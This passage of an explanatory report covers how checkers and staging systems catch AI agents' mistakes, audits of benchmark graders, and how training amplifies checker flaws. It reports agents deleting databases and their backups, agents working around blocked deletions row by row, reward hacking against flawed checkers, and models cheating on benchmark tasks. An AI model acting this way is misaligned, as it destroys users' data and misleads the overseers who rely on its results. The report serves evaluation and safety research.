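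On small sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. On the risky tasks, average time rose from about 26 to 31 seconds when a person approved every request, and fell to 24 when the person rejected them, because the agent stopped earlier. After Cordon undid a failed step, the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. With Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, it could resume in at most 12 of 15, partly because Git doesn't restore some file permissions.

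Cordon's validation rules cover secrets, authority and recovery, but none requires the agent to reach the user's goal. An airline could add its postcondition to the validation phase, where the checker can read the staged result.

### Staged file changes

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases of harm where they could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

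The YoloFS system sits between the agent and the disk and stages every change. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

A test of YoloFS gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight.

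In the other three, it detected the changes and accepted them. For example, it treated an installation script overwriting the project's settings as normal. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't measure whether users would notice. A frame condition protecting the settings file would have caught the overwrite automatically.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's attention an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9, because YoloFS doesn't have to ask before changes it can undo.

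### What can't be staged

Staging can delay an email or a payment, but it can't reverse one after release. While an email waits in an outbox, a checker can test its recipient and wording but not whether it will arrive. Once it has arrived, the agent can only send a correction, and once money has reached an outside party, the airline can only ask for it back. Cordon therefore leaves released effects to audit or compensation rather than rollback.

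Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks for permission before sensitive reads. Cordon can't stage changes made by a tool whose effects it can't observe, so it blocks the tool or records that the action went beyond its control.

A waiting request also gets no reply. If the agent needs the payment company's answer to choose its next step, it has to release the request first and treat the rest of the task as a new transaction.

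### What decided the damage in databases

The damage from an agent's action on a live database depends partly on what the database can undo. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, November 2026) reports a two-part experiment. In one part, scripts made up to 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, in each of four database systems. In the other, small open-weight models worked as agents in nine systems, on tasks such as cleaning up test data. Both parts varied the database system and the agent's permissions, and the scripted part also varied whether there was a backup.

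They marked one record in 50 as protected and compared the database before and after each run. A loss counted as permanent only if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after an attempt to recover it with the database's own tools. In the agent runs, only Cassandra and ClickHouse had a built-in way to undo such losses, so the researchers later replayed the damaging runs on those two and tried it. Here are four of the nine systems with their default permissions and no added backup:

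| Database system | Runs with a loss before recovery | Runs with a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% |

Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes, so a check ten minutes later would find the damage too late to restore the table this way. The recovery attempts ran within seconds, which favours ClickHouse. MySQL might do better in practice, because the researchers had cleared the log of changes it keeps by default.

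Backups made the clearest difference. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of scripted mistake and database system caused permanent data loss. None did with the minimum backup described in each system's documentation. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, so there was no newer work to lose.

Restricting permissions helped only when it blocked the operation that caused the data loss. On Valkey, taking away the command that empties a whole database reduced the share of runs that permanently lost original records from 11.1% to zero. On PostgreSQL, the share stayed at 4.9% because agents could still delete individual rows. In some runs, the agent tried to empty or delete a table, was blocked, and then deleted rows from the same table.

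The rate of permanent loss also varied by model, from 3.0% to 16.8% of runs under default permissions. The researchers didn't test frontier models, whose rates may be quite different. More than half of the runs with permanent losses lost only a backup copy, mostly because one task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. Some users would consider it correct to remove the copy in that case.

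A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Kaya and colleagues describe two incidents from 2026 in which a coding agent deleted a live database together with its backups. In both, the hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies. One provider then changed its system to delay deletions, which is a simple form of staging.

### A rule for the flight

The customer's request needs all three kinds of check. Suppose the airline can stage changes to its own database and queue refund requests to an outside payment company.

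| When | What must hold | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before cancelling | R1 is the customer's only active Thursday booking, it is refundable, and its recorded price is £420 | Ask the customer or stop |
| While the changes are staged | R1 is cancelled, R2 is active, and the queued refunds for R1 add up to £420, all to the original card | Discard the changes |
| After release | The live database shows R1 cancelled and R2 active, and the payment company's records show £420 refunded to the card | Check again if the answer is unknown, and call a person if the refund has failed |

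The airline's software should repeat the test of R1 as it commits the cancellation, in case a clerk has changed the booking. It should then send the refund request with an idempotency key, and wait until the last check has passed before sending the email confirming that the refund is complete.

The payment company could still refuse the refund after the airline has cancelled R1. The airline can keep the seat off sale until the refund goes through, so that it can reactivate the booking if the refund fails. A short hold on every cancelled seat would also let the airline restore R2 if the agent cancelled it by mistake, provided the final check runs before the hold expires.

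## How often checkers are wrong, and how the errors are found

The audits of AppWorld and WorkArena, of tool contracts, and of computer-use and robot tasks each found errors in particular benchmarks. A simpler way to test almost any checker is to run it on results already known to be right or wrong and see whether its verdicts match.

### Testing a checker

The test cases should include a reference solution, a run in which the agent did nothing, runs that fall just short of the goal, and valid alternatives to the reference solution. Here is a set for the improved flight specification, "R1 is cancelled, R2 is active, and the refunds for R1 add up to £420, all paid to the customer's card".

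| Test case | Right verdict | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: R1 cancelled, £420 refunded to the card | pass | none |
| No work: nothing changed | fail | R1 cancelled, total of £420 |
| Near-miss: R1 cancelled, no refund | fail | total of £420 |
| Near-miss: refund of £402 | fail | total of £420 |
| Near-miss: £420 as travel credit | fail | customer's card |
| Near-miss: R2 cancelled as well | fail | R2 active |
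| Alternative: refunds of £400 and £20 to the card | pass | none |
| Alternative: the agent also looks up R2's price | pass | none |

The checker gets all eight right. The developer then removes one condition at a time and repeats the test. Without "R2 is active", the checker passes the run that cancelled both flights, so the set does test that condition. Removing "R1 is cancelled" changes no verdict, because the only case that breaks this condition is the run that did nothing, and that run still fails because it issued no refund. The set needs another near-miss, in which the agent refunds £420 but leaves R1 active, to detect when a checker doesn't test for the cancellation.

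Zhang and colleagues used tests of this kind on existing benchmarks in their November 2026 paper on Veritas, the system in which a language model writes checkers. They also ran some checkers three times and found that the verdicts changed between runs for two SWE-bench tasks out of 140. Whenever a verdict differed from the expected one, they decided by hand whether the checker or the test case was wrong.

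The test cases used to find a checker's errors are often wrong themselves. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a program tried to produce solutions that narrowly failed by cutting the reference script short or damaging its output. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results, but 34 of those 44 were correctly accepted because they met every requirement. In some of the 34, the missing lines had only printed messages.

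*AgentProofBench* (2026) provides similar test cases for web agents' checkers. It links each false acceptance to the requirement that the result violated, so the checker's author can see what to repair.

A perfect score shows only that a checker was right on the cases tested, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes about its own error rates of zero. Even correctly rejecting a random sample of 60 wrong results barely rules out a 5% error rate, because a checker that accepts 5% of wrong results has a 4.6% chance of rejecting all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

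### An audit of six benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues found defects in the official checkers of all six benchmarks they audited. They confirmed each defect by running a result through the real checker.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | 57 accept a near-miss, or can't tell no work from correct work by comparing databases |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to an incomplete solution |
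| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong result or reject a right one |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on an identical answer, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 70 | 3 accept a defective result |

The 57 weak τ²-bench tasks have one of two problems. In 33, the checker rejects a run that does nothing, but it accepts at least one near-miss, such as a run with one step missing or one value slightly off. It catches about 53% of the near-misses on these tasks. In the other 24, all from the airline domain, the correct run leaves the database unchanged, for example because the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants. On 23 of these, nothing else counts towards the score, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. These checks still fail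 an agent that makes a forbidden change, but they can't show whether the customer got an answer.

The checker did not reject a valid alternative solution on any τ²-bench task. However, the alternatives were small variations, such as an extra read-only call, so this is weak evidence of how the checker would treat a quite different solution.

MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but the judge rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40 tasks.

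For Agents' Last Exam, one model read the checkers' code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 suspected defects and confirmed 36. Two were not defects, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' setup. A model can easily produce a long list of complaints about a checker, so it is worth requiring a runnable counterexample for each one.

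### What Veritas knows when it writes a checker

Veritas writes a checker before any agent has attempted the task. Veritas gets the task description and the starting state, but no reference solution, official tests or example runs. For τ²-bench, it also gets the list of tools and the author's note on what the task is meant to test, but not the airline's policy. Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent.

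The first is a list of the evidence the checker will have. For τ²-bench, this is the messages and the database before and after the run. For Terminal-Bench, it is only the final files. If the database can answer a question, it takes precedence over the messages, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so. If nothing on the list can show whether a requirement was met, Veritas has to leave that requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test.

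In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. The researchers removed the verification step from a correct run but kept the conversation, in which the customer gave a date of birth. A checker written without the additions accepted the date of birth as proof of verification. The Veritas checker required the database record and rejected the run.

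The second addition is a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, which the model can search for requirements that the task doesn't state. In one airline task, a silver member wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Plain Claude Code saw no bags on any existing basic-economy booking and concluded that the allowance was zero. With Veritas's additions, it found a rule giving silver members two free bags in economy and correctly guessed that basic economy allowed one fewer.

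The third is a set of nine writing principles. Besides the rule about loose checks mentioned earlier, they require the model to judge results rather than methods, to fail a run in which the agent only claims success, and to make sure the finished checker loads. A separate program then tests the checker. If the checker crashes or accepts a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model gets one chance to rewrite it.

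### Cohen's kappa

Zhang and colleagues compare each checker's verdicts with the official ones, using only tasks and results that passed their tests. The share of matching verdicts would be misleading. If 80 of 100 runs are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V) × (1 − p_L)

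Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match, p_V is the share of runs the checker passes, and p_L is the share that the official checker passes. For the checker that rejects everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.8, so κ = 0. Suppose another checker passes 15 of the 20 right runs and 5 of the 80 wrong ones. It matches on 90 runs, p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

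A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative score means less agreement than chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues also count a missing verdict as wrong, so a checker that never runs lowers the score.

### How well Veritas did

The table compares Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. All of them used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kappa, seven coding agents | Kappa, Veritas |
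|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas came first on all four, but by only 0.03 to 0.08, and each score came from a single run. Repeating the τ²-bench test with plain Claude Code changed its kappa by 0.083, more than Veritas's lead there. The spread among the seven coding agents is a firmer result. With the same model, they ranged from nearly useless to fairly good as checkers, depending on the software around the model.

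With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas also beat each model maker's coding agent on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it lost to Codex on the three benchmarks with enough checkers to compare.

Removing one addition at a time on τ²-bench lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.73 without the evidence list, to 0.47 without the rule library, and to 0.25 without the writing principles. The same coding agent scored 0.56 with no additions, well above its score without the principles alone. When the model had more information but no principles, it wrote more assertions and rejected more correct runs.

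The rule library gave the model a partial view of the rules behind the scoring, because its airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks and its banking rules from the benchmark's policy documents. A real airline could supply its own policy, but a checker for an unfamiliar business might not have rules that match so closely, so the library might help less there.

### Rejecting right work or accepting wrong work

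The generated checkers erred mostly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers from Veritas rejected 97% of runs that did nothing and 89% of the incomplete or damaged results, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this, since they affected only 7 of 189 results.

The official checkers were more often too lenient than too strict. Of the 158 suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam that survived refutation, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. This is probably because an author who runs the checker on the reference solution sees at once if it rejects that solution, but may not notice that it accepts wrong answers until someone submits one that passes. A model that writes a checker without a reference solution can't run this test. In one Terminal-Bench task, two coding agents guessed the exact answer incorrectly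 and wrote checkers that rejected the correct one.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends on what it tests and who wrote it. Programs that compare mathematical answers tend to be too strict. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Tests of program code tend to be too lenient, except when language models write them. In one study, 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair, the same kind of error that Zhang and colleagues found.

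Veritas's scores have other limits. Most of the results it judged were constructed rather than produced by real attempts, which may be harder to judge. The official checkers can still be wrong on the selected tasks, so a generated checker may be marked down for correctly rejecting a bad run. Zhang and colleagues also haven't tested whether an agent improves more when it trains against a better checker.

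### SWE-bench's tests

SWE-bench's tests are still not fully reliable after several rounds of expert review. Developers originally wrote them to confirm particular repairs, so the tests can reject a different repair that works equally well.

In the first review, described earlier, OpenAI had three experts examine each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid repairs, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. In the cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

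False rejections also remained. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 separately, and this review put the number at 249. The faults were of four kinds:

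- tests that require details the task never mentions
- descriptions that leave out requirements
- tests that cover too little of the requested feature
- descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more faults among those.

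Agents can sometimes pass a broken task. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that 80.3%, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. Some of these passes may be good work that happened to satisfy a bad test, and others may be false acceptances.

OpenAI therefore recommends neither version and suggests that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. A second version of SWE-bench Pro followed in September 2026. Any new benchmark will need more demanding tests than those Zhang and colleagues used on SWE-bench Verified, which 138 of 140 tasks passed. Each task had at most three test cases, so the 138 probably include some that OpenAI's engineers would call faulty.

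### How much to trust a pass

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong results and rejects 10% of right ones. How reliable its verdicts are also depends on how often the agents succeed. The table shows 1,000 runs by agents that succeed on 60% of tasks and 1,000 by agents that succeed on 10%.

| | 60% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Right and passed | 540 | 90 |
| Wrong and passed | 20 | 45 |
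| Right and failed | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong and failed | 380 | 855 |
| Share of passes that are right | 540/560 = 96% | 90/135 = 67% |

With *s* for the success rate, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate, the last row is

P(right | pass) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a]

The checker is equally accurate for both agents, but its passes are right 96% of the time for the stronger agent and only 67% of the time for the weaker one. The weaker agent produces more wrong results, so there are more for the checker to accept by mistake. Failures are less reliable for the stronger agent, where 14% of them are false rejections, compared with 1% for the weaker agent.

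The same errors distort benchmark scores. The measured pass rate is

m = a + (1 − a − r) × s

which gives 56% for the stronger agents and 13.5% for the weaker ones. The real gap of 50 points shrinks to 42.5. A developer who knows *a* and *r* can solve the equation for *s* and correct the scores, provided the error rates are the same for both groups.

### Why more attempts mean more false passes

Many systems let an agent try again until it passes. The feature in which Anthropic's grader sends back drafts, for example, allows up to 20 rounds. If an agent makes 20 wrong attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

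1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the agent keeps repeating a mistake that the checker misses on 5% of tasks, all 20 attempts pass on those tasks and none pass on the others, so the chance that at least one wrong attempt passes stays at 5%. That chance can be much higher if the agent varies its mistakes or learns from the checker's feedback.

The number of attempts before the first pass also affects how likely that pass is to be right. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at half the tasks and can't do the other half. With the same error rates and independent attempts, 89% of passes on the first attempt are right. By the fifth attempt, most of the tasks the agent can do have already passed, so most of the remaining tasks are ones it can't do, and only 33% of new passes are right.

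Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that passing answers to mathematics problems were more often wrong when the model had needed more attempts. People judged 28% of passing answers wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models judged only 24% and 13% of the same kind of answers wrong at five to eight attempts, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human check here.

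*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concluded that a weak model can't match a strong one by making more attempts if the tests let too many wrong answers through. If a false acceptance would do enough harm, it is better not to attempt the task. For the flight, a false pass could leave the customer without £420, so after several failures it may be wiser to call a person than to keep trying. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proposes measuring a checker's errors, including how often repeated verdicts share the same mistake, before deciding how far to rely on it.

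### Optimising against a checker

Training can magnify a checker's errors even more, because it changes the agent so that it passes more often. Suppose the flight checker doesn't test the payment method. Card refunds time out in 10% of runs, while travel credit always goes through, and before training the agent issues credit in 1% of runs. As a crude model of training, multiply the share of each choice by its pass rate after every round, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. After *k* rounds, the share of runs with travel credit is

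0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ᵏ)

This figure is 66% after 50 rounds and 99.7% after 100. An audit before training would have found a false acceptance in about 1% of runs.

The share grows because the wrong result passes the check more often than the right one. Random errors do less damage because no behaviour triggers them more often than another. In theory, they mainly slow learning, multiplying its speed by the factor 1 − a − r from the formula above, which is 0.85 here.

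The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly fit this account. In one, a training program reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A different model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the planted flaw. A flaw that worked only half the time had no such effect, because relying on it didn't bring enough reward.

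An error rate measured before training can also go out of date. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, includes one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The survey recommends scoring the trained agent with both the checker used in training and several it has never encountered. An agent that has really improved should do well on both. In the flight example, even one extra checker that compared the whole refund entry with a reference state would reveal the travel credit.

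### How often agents cheat

According to NIST, the US standards agency, cheating on agent benchmarks is already a problem for evaluators and may get worse as models become more capable. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's was 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

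Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward even if the model didn't do the task (TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). But the cheating rates don't measure how often checkers are wrong, or how much of the cheating came from faulty checkers in training. Some of the cheating would also break an ordinary frame condition. In an example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

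Small differences between models may be noise, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Opus 5.5's rate was 11% on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was still the lowest rate on the test, and the next-lowest was 39%.
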